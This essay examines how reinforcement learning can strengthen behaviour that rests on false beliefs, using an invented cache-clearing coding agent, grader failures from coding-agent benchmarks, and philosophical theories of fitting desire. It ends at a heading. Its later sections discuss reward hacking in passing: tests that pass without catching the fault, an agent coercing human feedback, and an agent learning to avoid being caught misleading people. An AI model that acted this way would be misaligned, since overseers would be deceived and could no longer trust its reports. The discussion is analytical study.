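# When reward reinforces behaviour that rests on false beliefs

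## How a reward signal changes a learning system

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the learner, by having it try actions and giving it a number, the reward signal, for what it did. Training then changes the learner so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. The reward usually depends on the action or its result, and rarely on what the learner believed when it acted, so it can strengthen behaviour based on a false belief.

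In an invented example, a coding agent (a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands) is working on a program with a failing test. The agent concludes that an outdated cache, a store of saved results that the program reuses, is causing the failure. It clears the cache and runs the test again, and the test passes. But the cache was fine. The test had failed because it depends on a remote server that was briefly down, and the server came back between the two runs. The training process records a pass and gives a reward of 1. Because short outages end by themselves, a pass regularly follows the clearing of a cache over many training tasks, and the agent learns to clear caches whenever it meets a failure of this kind. Published work on coding agents contains similar cases.

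The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, given what it observes. For example, after reading the log of the failed test, it might clear the cache with probability 0.3 and inspect the code with probability 0.7. A value function is a learner's estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation. Haas's *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, uses the example of making coffee to distinguish this estimate from reward. Drinking the coffee may be rewarding and grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but grinding has expected value because it is a necessary step towards drinking the coffee. Where reward comes from in an animal is a hard question, but in machine learning, Haas notes, a researcher designs it to convey what the system should achieve.

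### The temporal-difference update

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook of the field, devote a chapter, *Temporal-Difference Learning*, to a method that corrects each estimate of value by means of the estimate that comes after it. They illustrate it with a driver who expects to be home in 30 minutes and after 25 minutes is still in a traffic jam, with perhaps another 25 to go. The driver need not wait until arrival to learn that the first estimate was too low, since the new total of 50 minutes already corrects it. The simplest form of the update is

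V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Here V(s) is the estimated value of the current situation s, s′ is the next situation, and r is the reward received in moving between them. The discount factor γ sets how much weight future rewards get, and the learning rate α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The expression in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the difference between what the learner predicted and what it then found.

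Suppose that a sound precedes food worth 1, much as in the mouse and cheese example in de Font-Reaulx's *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026). That example has no learning rate, so the value of the sound jumps to 1 after one pairing. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value rises in steps. Each trial ends with the food, so V(s′) is 0 and the discount factor has no effect.

| Pairing | Value of the sound before | Error | Value of the sound after |
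|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

The error halves each time, and the value approaches 1. Value also spreads to earlier cues. If a light regularly comes before the sound, the light gains value from the sound, although food never follows the light directly. Grinding the coffee beans gains value in the same way.

Every term on the right-hand side of the update is a reward, an estimate of reward or a constant. No term represents a belief about why the food arrives or whether that belief is true. If a timer released both the sound and the food, a mouse that somehow believed the sound produced the food would reach 0.875 in the same number of trials as a mouse without that belief. The same holds if we replace the sound with clearing the cache and the food with a passing test. A mistaken belief affects the update only when it affects the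 reward. If the server stays down longer than usual, the test fails again, r is 0, and the value of clearing the cache falls from 0.875 to 0.4375. This update lowers the estimate but does not replace the false explanation of the failure with a true one.

### Rewarding a language model

Language models go through two phases of training, as Herrmann and Levinstein explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). In pretraining the model predicts how passages of text continue, and the training process adjusts its parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, to make the actual next word more probable. Reward enters in the second phase, fine-tuning. The usual methods there adjust the policy directly, with a policy-gradient update. The model writes an output y in answer to a prompt x, the output receives a reward R, and the parameters θ move by

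α (R − b) ∇ log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives that output, and the gradient ∇ is the direction of change in θ that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. The baseline b is often the average reward over several attempts at the same prompt. Outputs that beat the baseline become more likely and the rest less likely. Say the agent makes four attempts at the failing test: in two it clears the cache and runs the test again, and in two it gives up. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, and clearing the cache gets a push of +0.5. Had the agent in the other two attempts merely run the test again, all four would have earned 1 and none would have received any push. So whether the mistaken habit gains strength depends partly on what else the agent happened to try. In the simplest version, moreover, the factor (R − b) applies to every word of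 the output alike, including a line of reasoning in which the model wrote that the cache was out of date.

An evaluator, the person or model that judges the behaviour, determines the numerical reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces several answers to a prompt, people rate them, and training gradually makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. Usually a second model learns to predict the ratings and then does much of the rating. For code, developers can use an automated evaluator, or grader, such as a suite of tests that returns 1 if the final program passes and 0 otherwise. This is an outcome reward, which depends on the result and not on the steps that led to it.

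Graders like this make mistakes similar to the one in the cache case. *SWE-Cycle* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, describes one from a task in which an agent had to write tests for Ansible, a tool that automates computer management. A good test fails because of the fault in the code and passes after the repair. The agent's tests imported a function that existed only after the repair, so on the faulty code they crashed before any of their checks ran. The grading script required the tests to fail before the repair and pass after it. They did, so they received full marks even though they could not detect the fault.

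A repair can also pass a relevant test and still be wrong. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examines the first self-test that passed in each of 893 runs of the model Qwen3.6-27B. In about half of the runs, the agent had chosen the file or module that held the benchmark's hidden tests, yet 28% of the repairs in those runs failed the hidden tests. *AuraForge* (2026), which deals with security tests for training coding agents, examines 179 wrong verdicts and traces several kinds of error to tests written against a single implementation. Such a test can reject a correct repair that takes a different approach, or accept a repair that closes only the specific security hole it checks.

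Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, examined the steps agents took in 1,136 successful runs by eight models, rather than only whether the runs passed. They classed 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent reached a working repair but retried blindly, repeatedly broke the code, did not check its work properly or took steps in a disordered sequence. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models. Their score measures disorder rather than false belief, and either can occur without the other. The finding still matters for training because developers commonly build training sets by keeping every run that passed.

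### Ascribing beliefs and motivations

A language model might clear a cache without believing anything about caches, so calling an agent mistaken needs justification. Here, a belief is an internal state that represents the world as being some way and guides behaviour accordingly. This definition doesn't imply consciousness. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *does chatgpt have a mind?*, look for the same two ingredients, internal representations and dispositions to act. Representation alone is not enough. *Are language models rational?* (2024) stresses that minds contain many kinds of representation, and that beliefs are distinguished by being correct only when they are true. If the cache is current, an agent is therefore mistaken if it believes the cache is outdated, but not if it only considers the possibility.

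Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The supposed beliefs should be mostly true where one would expect the model to know the answer (accuracy), and they should fit together logically and survive rephrasing (coherence). The model should represent truth in the same way across subjects (uniformity), and the representation should help determine its output (use). Accuracy alone is a poor guide. In earlier work, they re-examined a probe, a small separate model meant to read beliefs from a language model's internal activity. Other researchers had reported that the probe was highly accurate, but its accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy still matters in the study of false beliefs, because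 one can identify a false belief, such as one about a cache, only in a system that is right about much else. The requirement applies only to questions with settled answers, and Herrmann and Levinstein expect a method that works on those to extend later to systematic errors.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested for beliefs through behaviour alone, without probes. They took 500 cases in each of three domains (screening for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments) and asked each model 16 questions about every case, including requests for a probability, plain decisions and bets at stated odds. If a model has a belief about whether a certain player is the werewolf, then one number, its degree of belief, should largely predict all 16 answers. For highly capable models, it did. A number inferred from one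 group of answers correctly ordered the answers in another group in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons, while weaker models did much worse. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept these results and still deny that the models believe anything. Their tests were also limited to single decisions about a yes-or-no unknown, which are quite different from a long coding session.

They also had two models reason about the same case several times, and after each stretch of reasoning they asked repeatedly for a probability. Differences between the stretches of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. A belief like the one about the cache may therefore form during a single run and be confined to it, whereas the reward for that run changes parameters that every later run shares.

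A motivation is a lasting internal state that steers a system towards or away from something across situations. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, define a related but stricter concept. In their definition, a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. They left open how far the networks of the time did this. The agent's habit could be much simpler, just a learned response to a certain error message. It would look more like a motivation if the agent searched for another way to clear the cache when the usual command was blocked.

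An agent has a final motivation when it pursues something for its own sake, and an instrumental motivation when it pursues something because it believes that doing so will lead to something else. If an agent clears a cache to repair a program, its motivation is instrumental and should lapse once it learns that the cache was fine. If it still clears caches, even in programs with no fault, then either the motivation has become final or the agent has formed a habit that no longer needs the belief. Training may offer no way to tell these cases apart. Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment by Langosco and others (2022) in which a learner in a toy environment earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key for each. There were more boxes than keys during training, so collecting every key made sense. When the experimenters provided more keys than boxes, the learner kept collecting keys, most of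 which no longer opened anything. Whether a motivation is fitting, meaning that its object merits pursuit and the beliefs behind it are true, is a separate question. Researchers also dispute whether the learner comes to want reward itself.

### Where the false belief can sit

Philosophers of desire and machine-learning researchers have approached the problem differently, and no single source lists all the places where the false belief can occur. Variants of the cache case illustrate four. First, the learner may be wrong, as when the agent blames the cache for a failure that the server caused. Second, the evaluator may be wrong. For example, the agent clears the cache and reports that it has repaired the program, and a human reviewer believes the report without running the program and gives a high rating. Third, the design of the reward may contain the error, as when a designer who thinks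 that outdated caches cause most failures awards a point for every cache the agent clears. Fourth, the learner may be wrong about its grader. It may clear the cache only because it believes that the grader searches the log for that command, when the grader only runs the tests.

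## What it means for a motivation to be fitting

A response is fitting when its object merits it. Fear fits a fearsome thing, blame fits a blameworthy person, and desire fits a desirable outcome. In *Fittingness*, Howard and Rowland trace the idea to moral philosophers of the late nineteenth and mid-twentieth centuries, and say it then nearly disappeared until the 2000s. They credit Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson with distinguishing an emotion's shape from its size. Someone who panics at a wasp has the shape right, since wasps can hurt people, but the size wrong.

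A motivation often depends on beliefs as well as an object. Suppose a man walks to the station because he wants to meet his sister and believes her train arrives at noon. If she is coming tomorrow, she is still worth meeting, but today's walk is pointless. A fitting motivation therefore needs both a worthy object and true beliefs. This adds a condition on beliefs to Howard and Rowland's definition, which concerns only the response and its object.

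### Useful, rational and rewarded motivations

Suppose a rich eccentric offers a prize to anyone who sincerely admires a certain villain. The prize is a good reason to try to admire the villain, but it does not make him admirable. Philosophers usually discuss a more extreme case, in which a demon threatens to kill you unless you value a saucer of mud. This case is a problem for T. M. Scanlon's view that a thing is valuable if and only if there are reasons to value it, because the threat seems to be a reason to value the mud, yet the mud is worthless. The wrong-kind-of-reason problem is that some considerations favour having an attitude without showing anything good about its object.

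Howard and Rowland report that some philosophers deny that the demon's threat is a reason to value the mud. Others hold that benefits and threats are the only genuine reasons for attitudes. One can also define value through fittingness, so that a thing is valuable if it is fitting to value it. The demon then causes no difficulty, whichever side is right about reasons, because the threat does not make the mud merit being valued.

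A reward for an action differs from a prize for an attitude. If a neighbour pays a boy to dig a hole, digging is a way to get money, and the boy's motivation to dig is fitting as long as the money is worth having and the neighbour means to pay. But the payment does not make it fitting for him to want holes for their own sake. If he comes to love holes after a summer of digging, the payment explains that love but does not justify it, although a reward may sometimes be evidence that a thing is good.

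Fit also differs from rationality. Suppose you falsely believe that your hotel is on fire, and you jump into the canal. Parfit says in *Rationality and Reasons* that jumping may be rational, because rationality depends on your beliefs, but that you have no reason to jump, because facts provide reasons. Similarly, if you don't know that a dangerous treatment would save your life, it would be irrational to take it, even though you have most reason to do so. In the hotel, your wish to stay alive is fitting, but your wish to jump is not, because the belief that connects them is false. If you formed that belief because of a false alarm, it would be reasonable, but the wish to jump would be just as unfitting.

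### Conditioned desires and lost beliefs

The false belief in the hotel example is easy to find, but Noggle (1995), in *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire*, describes a man who seems not to have one. A psychologist kidnapped Jack and conditioned him, and now Jack has a strong urge to bark like a dog whenever he sees someone in a necktie. He doesn't think barking does any good. Jill lives in a culture where mourners wear ties and people greet them by barking. Her desire to bark rests on a true belief about how to show respect.

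Noggle argues that conditioning left Jack with a "quasi-belief". He starts from the idea that a person who desires an end and believes that an action promotes it will, other things being equal, come to desire the action. A quasi-belief can take the place of the belief in producing the desire. It also represents an action as promoting an end, but it does not come from reasoning, and new information does not dislodge it. The person cannot find it by introspection and may deny its content. If Jack got an electric shock whenever he failed to bark, his quasi-belief is roughly that barking prevents pain. Noggle calls a desire alien when it comes from a quasi-belief that contradicts something the person believes.

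As evidence, he describes pulling his hand back from a knife a week after cutting himself while opening a box, although his estimate of the danger had hardly changed. He also watched children in baseball practice flinch from the ball long after they were convinced that raising the glove was safer.

The content of a quasi-belief depends on which desire the reward satisfied. In another of Noggle's examples, a co-worker gives Hansel a cookie whenever he works hard. After three months the cookies stop, but Hansel keeps working hard. If he was famished and the cookie was his only food all day, he has acquired the quasi-belief that hard work relieves hunger. If he was well fed and enjoyed the recognition, his quasi-belief is that hard work promotes self-esteem. Hunger should make him work harder only if he was famished when he got the cookies. If Hansel believes that hard work will raise his self-esteem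 but won't feed him, his desire to work is alien only if he had been famished.

Jack's quasi-belief is a belief in the broad sense used so far, and it is false. Noggle asks whether the problem with Jack's desire is that the quasi-belief is false or that it conflicts with what Jack believes. He answers that the falsity explains why satisfying this desire creates no value, on a theory in which satisfying desires creates value. He still finds the conflict repugnant, because information that has bypassed Jack's reason is guiding what Jack does. He expects falsity and conflict mostly to coincide in practice, since conditioning tracks the truth less well than the processes that form ordinary beliefs.

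Some conditioned behaviour may involve no representation at all. Noggle cites experiments in which rats that had sought a food many times kept seeking it after the experimenters tainted it, although rats trained differently could draw the right conclusion. He infers that the rat's information about the food is cut off from the rest of what it knows. But he also mentions theorists who posit a simple form of memory that links a stimulus to a response. If they are right, the rat may no longer represent the food's effects, and such a habit contains nothing that could be false. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober 2024) recounts a pure case imagined by the philosopher Warren Quinn. Radioman turns on every radio he comes across, but he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. If something is wrong with his disposition, it is that turning on radios is not worth doing.

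Suppose a believer has prayed every morning for thirty years to please God, and now correctly concludes that there is no God. She may still feel, when she skips the prayer, that she has let someone down. Her beliefs are now true, but her devotion has no object that could merit it. She could give it up, or redirect it towards her congregation or the kindness she thought God commanded. Her old motivation doesn't settle which of these would be faithful to it, because she never had to choose while she believed. Theorists of artificial agents call this an ontological crisis. It occurs when an agent revises its picture of what exists and its goals refer to things that are missing from the new picture.

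Sometimes the object of a motivation exists but the reason for pursuing it has gone. Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, imagines someone who has so often turned on a tap and enjoyed a cool drink that she now wants to turn on taps for its own sake. Hubin calls her desire basic, because whether a desire is basic depends on its present relation to her other attitudes, not on its history. The desire no longer rests on any belief about water, so a false belief about water can't undermine it. A man who crosses town to a pharmacy because it was once the only one to stock his medicine is mistaken if he thinks it still is. If he knows it isn't and goes anyway, the question is whether the walk has some value, and it may.

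### Hume's restriction

David Hume would have found nothing unreasonable in the woman's desire to turn on taps. He held that a passion cannot by itself be contrary to reason, because it doesn't represent anything and so cannot be false. It is unreasonable only when it rests on a false judgement, either that something exists or that an action will have a certain effect, and even then, strictly speaking, the fault is in the judgement. Hubin illustrates the two kinds of false judgement with a man who wears a garlic necklace because he believes in vampires, and a man who keeps away from a precipice because he thinks its edge may turn to whipped cream. Hubin states Hume's condition in terms of irrational beliefs rather than false ones. The difference matters for the hotel guest who heard a false alarm, whose belief is false but not irrational.

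Hubin thinks that Hume's argument fails but that its conclusion is nearly right. The argument assumes that reason can assess only the truth of representations. Yet a gambler may know that the events he bets on are independent, care only about winning, and still bet as though each result affected the next. He makes a practical mistake without any false belief. But on Hubin's view, any basic desire that could logically be satisfied gives its owner some reason to act on it, including Hume's example of preferring the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger.

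Bond (1981), in *On Desiring the Desirable*, also confines error to belief, but for almost the opposite reason. Bond thinks people can desire only real forms of good. A desire can go wrong because its object lacks the good quality the person believes it has, but the quality itself is always good. Radioman looks like a counterexample, since he sees nothing good in a radio being on. Bond could reply that Radioman's disposition isn't a desire.

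### Brandt's test

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt set out a method for criticising final desires without first assuming which things are good. The method starts from the claim that people learn what to want largely through conditioning. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, describes this process in detail. A neutral thing becomes attractive when it accompanies something pleasant. The thought of a pleasant thing becomes repellent when something unpleasant regularly follows it. People also come to like things that resemble what they have already learned to like. Some of these associations are misleading. Piper suggests that an adult may crave condensed milk and neglect friendship because milk and comfort came together in infancy.

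In Brandt's remedy, "cognitive psychotherapy", a person repeatedly brings relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Despite its name, it is not a clinical treatment. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt excluded every other influence, including evaluative language, rewards and punishments, another person's prestige and induced relaxation. Velleman (1988) writes in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* that the permitted information consists of the accepted science of the day, factual claims justified by public evidence, and logic. A desire is irrational if it would not survive this process, and rational otherwise.

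Brandt identified four kinds of mistaken desire, for which Piper gives examples:

- Some desires depend on false beliefs. Someone wants to be a stockbroker because he thinks his parents want lifelong financial security for him, and then finds that they care more about his happiness.
- Others come from advertising or cultural bias instead of experience, such as a dislike of a low-prestige job that would in fact be satisfying.
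- A person may generalise from an untypical example, as when one bite leads him to expect that all dogs will bite.
- Severe early deprivation can produce exaggerated desires. Childhood poverty may leave a drive to accumulate wealth, and childhood neglect a drive for recognition.

The would-be stockbroker's desire is instrumental, so Hume could already criticise it. Brandt's test adds something once the person wants the job for its own sake. In the other cases, the mistake can lie in an association rather than in a belief the person would assert, much as it does in Jack's quasi-belief. The treatment works partly by breaking that association. For instance, someone who was bitten by one dog and now fears all dogs would dwell on how the others differ from it.

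Brandt recognised that his test might count too many desires as irrational, because almost every learned liking contains some accidental association. His examples were a liking for Christmas carols and affection for one's mother. He replied that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection would actually diminish it. Piper objects that what would actually happen is still a matter of imagined conditions, so Brandt has not separated it from what could conceivably happen. Piper adds that if Brandt had spoken of what will happen, nobody could call a desire irrational before trying the reflection. Brandt has the stronger argument about imagined conditions, since the fact that sugar would dissolve in water is a fact about sugar and not about what we can imagine. But Piper is right that we can often only guess which desires would fade.

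Stubborn desires are a more serious problem, because Brandt's definition counts a desire that resists the facts as rational. Piper points out that reflecting on a poor childhood may not weaken a desire for wealth, and may even strengthen it by giving its owner a reason for self-congratulation. Brandt accepted this consequence, and wrote that some likings qualify as rational because people learned them so firmly at an early age that nothing extinguishes them. A desire is therefore more likely to count as rational the more firmly it was conditioned. Sennett applies the definition to a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger, and to an alcoholic who goes on drinking after losing his family and his job, and both desires qualify as rational.

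Brandt also cannot say that the alcoholic is ignoring relevant facts, because he counted information as relevant only if it would affect the desire. As Piper observes, if medical findings about the liver don't change a desire for alcoholic oblivion, they are by definition irrelevant to its rationality. Brandt held that a desire is rational because it survives, whatever the cause, even if the person doesn't keep it because they recognise that it is rational. This meant he didn't have to judge beforehand which desires are good, but it also left him no grounds for calling the alcoholic's desire irrational.

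The test also rules out desires that seem blameless. Hubin thinks it matters whether a desire should survive the facts, not whether it would. Suppose you want tripe for dinner, but would lose the desire if you repeatedly and vividly imagined where tripe comes from. Hubin thinks this gives you no reason to order something else, because you would lose the desire through squeamishness and not through any fault in it. By contrast, an investor who wants shares in a company that is about to crash should lose her desire when she learns the facts, because she wanted the shares only to make money.

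Brandt proposed using the test to define "good" as what it is rational, in his sense, to desire. Velleman objects that this would change how people conduct their practical affairs. Under the new definition, a woman wondering whether a certain career would be good would be wondering what she would want after long reflection, and she might fairly ask why that should decide the matter. Brandt could answer that he meant to reform the word because, as Sennett reports, he thought "good" in ordinary English was too inflexible for the questions people want to raise about their desires. But he would then have to show that the new questions are better guides to living, and the cases of the alcoholic and the tripe suggest that sometimes they are not.

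The best defence of Brandt is to claim less for his test. Sennett notes that Brandt never argued that every desire must be either rational or irrational. One could recognise three classes: desires that the facts would alter, desires that they would create or strengthen, and desires that they would not affect. The alcoholic's craving would belong to the third class, and its persistence would no longer count in its favour. The test would then show whether a desire depends on ignorance, but not whether its object is worth having.

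In a passage that Loeb (1995) quotes, Peter Railton identifies a person's good with what that person would want himself to want if he were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning. The tripe eater's informed self might feel sick at the thought of the meal and still want his actual self to enjoy it. An alcoholic's informed self might crave a drink and wish that he did not. Railton's standard therefore handles both cases better than Brandt's, but it gives no grounds for criticising a craving that the informed self is content with. Murphy (1999) describes a consensus on this general approach among philosophers who define well-being by desire. They appeal to what a person would desire in suitable hypothetical conditions rather than to what the person actually desires.

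### Whether a final desire can be mistaken

What it means for a motivation to be fitting depends partly on what a desire is. *The Nature of Desire* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017) contrasts two classical conceptions. On the motivational conception, to desire something is to be inclined to bring it about. On the evaluative conception, it is to represent the thing as good in some way. Unlike an inclination, a representation can be false. The motivational conception goes well with a common way of contrasting desires with beliefs: a belief should change to match the world, whereas the world should change to match a desire.

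Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's 2014 reward theory, which Pober sets out and criticises, instead holds that to desire something intrinsically is to constitute it as a reward. A reward here is whatever triggers a certain kind of learning. The brain's reward system learns much as in the temporal-difference update, and Arpaly and Schroeder identify desire with the part of that system that registers reward received, not the part that predicts reward. In their example, an inexperienced dancer named Juan steps back as his partner approaches. The partner smiles, and Juan's brain releases a positive learning signal. Juan therefore wants the smile, probably because it signifies approval, which he wants for its own sake.

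If Juan's partner was smiling at someone across the room, Juan was wrong to take the smile as the approval he wanted. But on the reward theory he cannot be wrong to treat approval as a reward, because his reward system makes it one. The theory by itself provides no standard that a final desire could fail to meet, though the desire might still be bad according to a separate theory of value.

A reward system can err in its predictions. The reward systems of addicts consistently predict more reward from a drug than the drug delivers. Arpaly and Schroeder do not count these predictions as desires, and they conclude that addiction can reduce a person's responsibility because addictive behaviour does not come from intrinsic desires. Pober argues that the desire is the prediction. He imagines Marge, who finds the thought of frogs' legs disgusting, tries them out of politeness and loves them. If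 desiring something means being disposed to find it rewarding when one gets it, Marge presumably desired frogs' legs before she tasted them, whereas if it means predicting reward, she began to desire them only when she tasted them. On Pober's theory, then, a final desire can be mistaken, as the addict's is, but only about the amount of reward. If a drug delivered exactly the reward that the addict's brain predicted, his desire for it would not be mistaken, whatever the drug did to his life.

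In *Learning as an Inherent Dynamic of Belief and Desire*, his chapter in Lauria and Deonna's collection, Railton holds that experience corrects desires much as it corrects beliefs. A law student who longs to argue cases in court might win her first three and feel flat. She may have been right about everything the work involves, but she expected it to matter to her in a way that it did not. If her desire then weakens, that is a correction and not just a change. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that what she intrinsically desires determines what counts as a reward, whereas Railton holds that the desire is itself open to revision.

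Such correction can fail when the experience it relies on is misleading. If a father loves to watch his son win races, every victory will confirm that desire, even if the son is cheating. Flattery, too, can be exactly as pleasant as a vain person expects.

### Three tests

One can ask three separate questions about any motivation:

1. The belief test: are the beliefs on which it depends true? These include states like Jack's quasi-belief, whose content the agent may deny.
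2. The merit test: does its object merit pursuit, either for its own sake or as a means?
3. The survival test: would the motivation persist if the agent learned the relevant facts?

The tests can give different results in a single case. In a variant of Parfit's hotel case, there is no fire, but the foundations have given way and the building will collapse within a minute. A guest who is unaware of this smells smoke from the kitchen, believes that the hotel is on fire and jumps into the canal. The motivation to jump fails the belief test but passes the merit test, since jumping is the way to stay alive. The result of the survival test depends on how much the guest learns. The guest stays and dies if a porter shouts only that there is no fire, but jumps if the porter also mentions the foundations. An incomplete correction can thus remove a motivation that a complete one would preserve. Under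 the definition of fit that includes a condition on beliefs, the guest's motivation is unfitting, even though a friend would hope the guest had it.

Of the three tests, only the merit test can require realism about value, the view that some things are worth pursuing whatever anyone thinks or wants. Whether the hotel is on fire is a matter of fact. So is whether a desire would fade if its owner knew more, though that may be hard to find out. Piper notes that Brandt's method of finding out favours reflection over spontaneity, but she considers this unobjectionable, and the method assumes nothing about which ends are good. Even the merit test doesn't require realism when we apply it to a means and take the end for granted, because whether jumping saves the guest is also a matter of fact.

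The disagreement is about ends. Parfit holds that our reasons come from facts about what is worth achieving, not from our desires. A realist like him can say that oblivion is a bad thing to live for, even if the alcoholic would endorse it after complete reflection. On the desire-based theories he rejects, a person has reason to do whatever would fulfil their present desires, or whatever they would want to do after informed deliberation. Saying that an end lacks merit can then mean little more than that the person would drop it on learning the facts, so the merit test adds almost nothing to the survival test.

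Realists have to explain how anyone knows which ends have merit. Howard and Rowland mention two proposals. W. D. Ross thought that some truths about fittingness are self-evident, as in mathematics. D'Arms suggests studying the response itself, so that we learn what is shameful by understanding shame. This may work less well for pursuit than for shame, since people pursue things of every kind. Someone who rejects realism can still agree that the eccentric's prize does not make the villain admirable, but cannot say that the villain would be unworthy of admiration even if every fully informed person admired him.

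## Four accounts of how reward produces motivation

The update rules of reinforcement learning specify how reward changes a learner's estimates and parameters, but not what the learner comes to want. Researchers have given at least four accounts of how reward produces motivation. Reward may strengthen whatever thinking produced the behaviour. The learner may come to pursue reward itself. Training may keep any motivation that leads to well-rewarded behaviour, whatever its content. Or reward may be evidence about value, which the learner is trying to estimate.

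The coding agent learned to clear caches when its tests failed, but short server outages were causing the failures. If the agent now reads the server's log and learns that the caches were never at fault, whether it keeps clearing them depends on what the rewards taught it to want, and the four accounts differ on this.

### Strengthening what produced the behaviour

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that agents trained by reward will probably not want reward above all else. His essay concerns policy-gradient methods, which include the update used for language models. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

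In his main example, someone eats pizza with friends after work. The taste releases reward in the brain, and a process called credit assignment picks out the thoughts and decisions that led to it and makes them more likely in similar situations. The person might have thought that it would be fun to see friends, or that the pizza shop was nearby. If they weren't thinking about reward, there was no thought about reward to strengthen. If they had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, they would move a little towards caring about reward for its own sake.

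Turner then imagines a human who presses a button to reward an AI whenever it puts trash in a bin. The AI later works out what the button does and could press it itself, but Turner asks why it would want to. Training has strengthened its ways of spotting and picking up trash, and an AI that cares about trash could foresee that pressing the button would make it stop caring about trash. Turner sees no more reason to expect the AI to want reward than to expect an AI that had always worked in a blue room to want blue walls.

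Turner originally wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, but later issued a correction saying this is not generally true of policy-gradient methods. The update "chisels cognitive grooves" into the network by making certain actions more likely in certain situations. In the cache case, it raises the probability of the command and of the written reasoning that preceded it, but this leaves open which internal states change as a result.

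One difficulty is that Turner's argument depends on what the learner was thinking when the reward arrived. A language model has read about tests, graders and reward before it is first rewarded, so it may well be thinking about them. Turner acknowledges that pretraining changes the starting point in ways he had not tried to analyse. He could reply that this changes only the outcome, not the mechanism, since reward would strengthen thoughts about graders just as it strengthens thoughts about trash. That seems right, but then nobody can use his account alone to predict what motivations a language model will develop.

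The same is true of the agent that reads the server's log. The discovery will lead the agent to check the server if training strengthened a general habit of looking for the cause of a failure, but it won't by itself change what the agent does if training strengthened a direct link between the error message and the command.

### Too much and too little sculpting

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies how a future AI might resemble the human brain, describes two learning algorithms that run side by side. One learns about the world from observation, as when someone hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda and gains a belief but wants the same things as before. The other adjusts desires to fit reward, as when someone tries a new activity, enjoys it and gains a desire for it.

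New facts can still change decisions by changing what a person expects an action to achieve. But if clearing caches has become attractive in itself, the log can't remove that attraction. Only a change in reward can do that, and the reward continues because the tests are still passing.

In an earlier essay, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes imagines an agent with a small demon in her head. If her desire for something was worth 10 points and its reward turns out to be −5, the demon edits her desires to reduce the mismatch. The demon doesn't understand the world or what her desires mean, so it follows rules of thumb, such as adjusting the appeal of whatever she is thinking about at the time. The agent and the demon together form a system that maximises reward, but the agent herself pursues whatever the demon has made her want.

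Once a desire accurately predicts a reward, no mismatch remains to drive further changes. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers". A child who has learned to want candy may later learn that candy causes certain signals in the brain, but this won't make the child want the signals. The same rule would protect a mistake. If clearing the cache already predicts a passing test, the prediction error is close to zero, so the true explanation gets little or no credit when it is learned later.

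Experiments on rats support the idea that a learned value can outlast its original basis. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) reviews a study by Parkinson and colleagues in which a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then paired the sugar water with a chemical that made the rats sick. The rats still pressed a lever to see the cue, and Rigoli concludes that they had come to value it for its own sake. In another experiment, hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenters then fed some of them until they were full, but these rats still pressed as often as the hungry ones as long as no food came. When food did come, the full rats found that they didn't want it and stopped after a few trials. They had to experience the food in their new state before their behaviour changed, as Byrnes's picture suggests. However, none of these rats had started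 with a false belief, since the cue really had predicted sugar water and the value of the food changed only later.

Byrnes asks how long the sculpting of an agent's desires should continue. If it never stops, the desires fit the reward function ever more closely, including its errors. For example, an agent whose reward depends on human feedback might force people to give good feedback. Exploiting errors in the reward like this is called specification gaming, and it is the danger of too much sculpting.

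If designers stop the updates early, the agent keeps the desires it has at that point, which may depend on the order of its experiences or even on chance. Byrnes notes in *Reward Function Design* (2025) that the agent also judges plans by its learned value function, not by the reward function itself, and the two diverge in unfamiliar situations. He considers unfamiliar situations the more serious problem, because the concepts we use to state our wishes may not carry over to them. An agent that wants "human flourishing" may meet a case that fits some associations of the phrase and clashes with others. A person would think about the case until they knew how they felt about it, but an agent without human social instincts has no similar feelings to consult.

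Byrnes doubts that an agent always learns the intended desire before it learns to exploit errors, so designers may not be able to stop its desires from changing between the two. He expects an agent to learn not to get caught misleading people before it learns not to mislead them, because people get annoyed when they catch it. Designers who worry about false beliefs therefore face a trade-off between fixing an agent's desires, which preserves those it formed while it was mistaken, and letting them keep changing, which exposes them to any mistakes in the reward.

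### Pursuing reward itself

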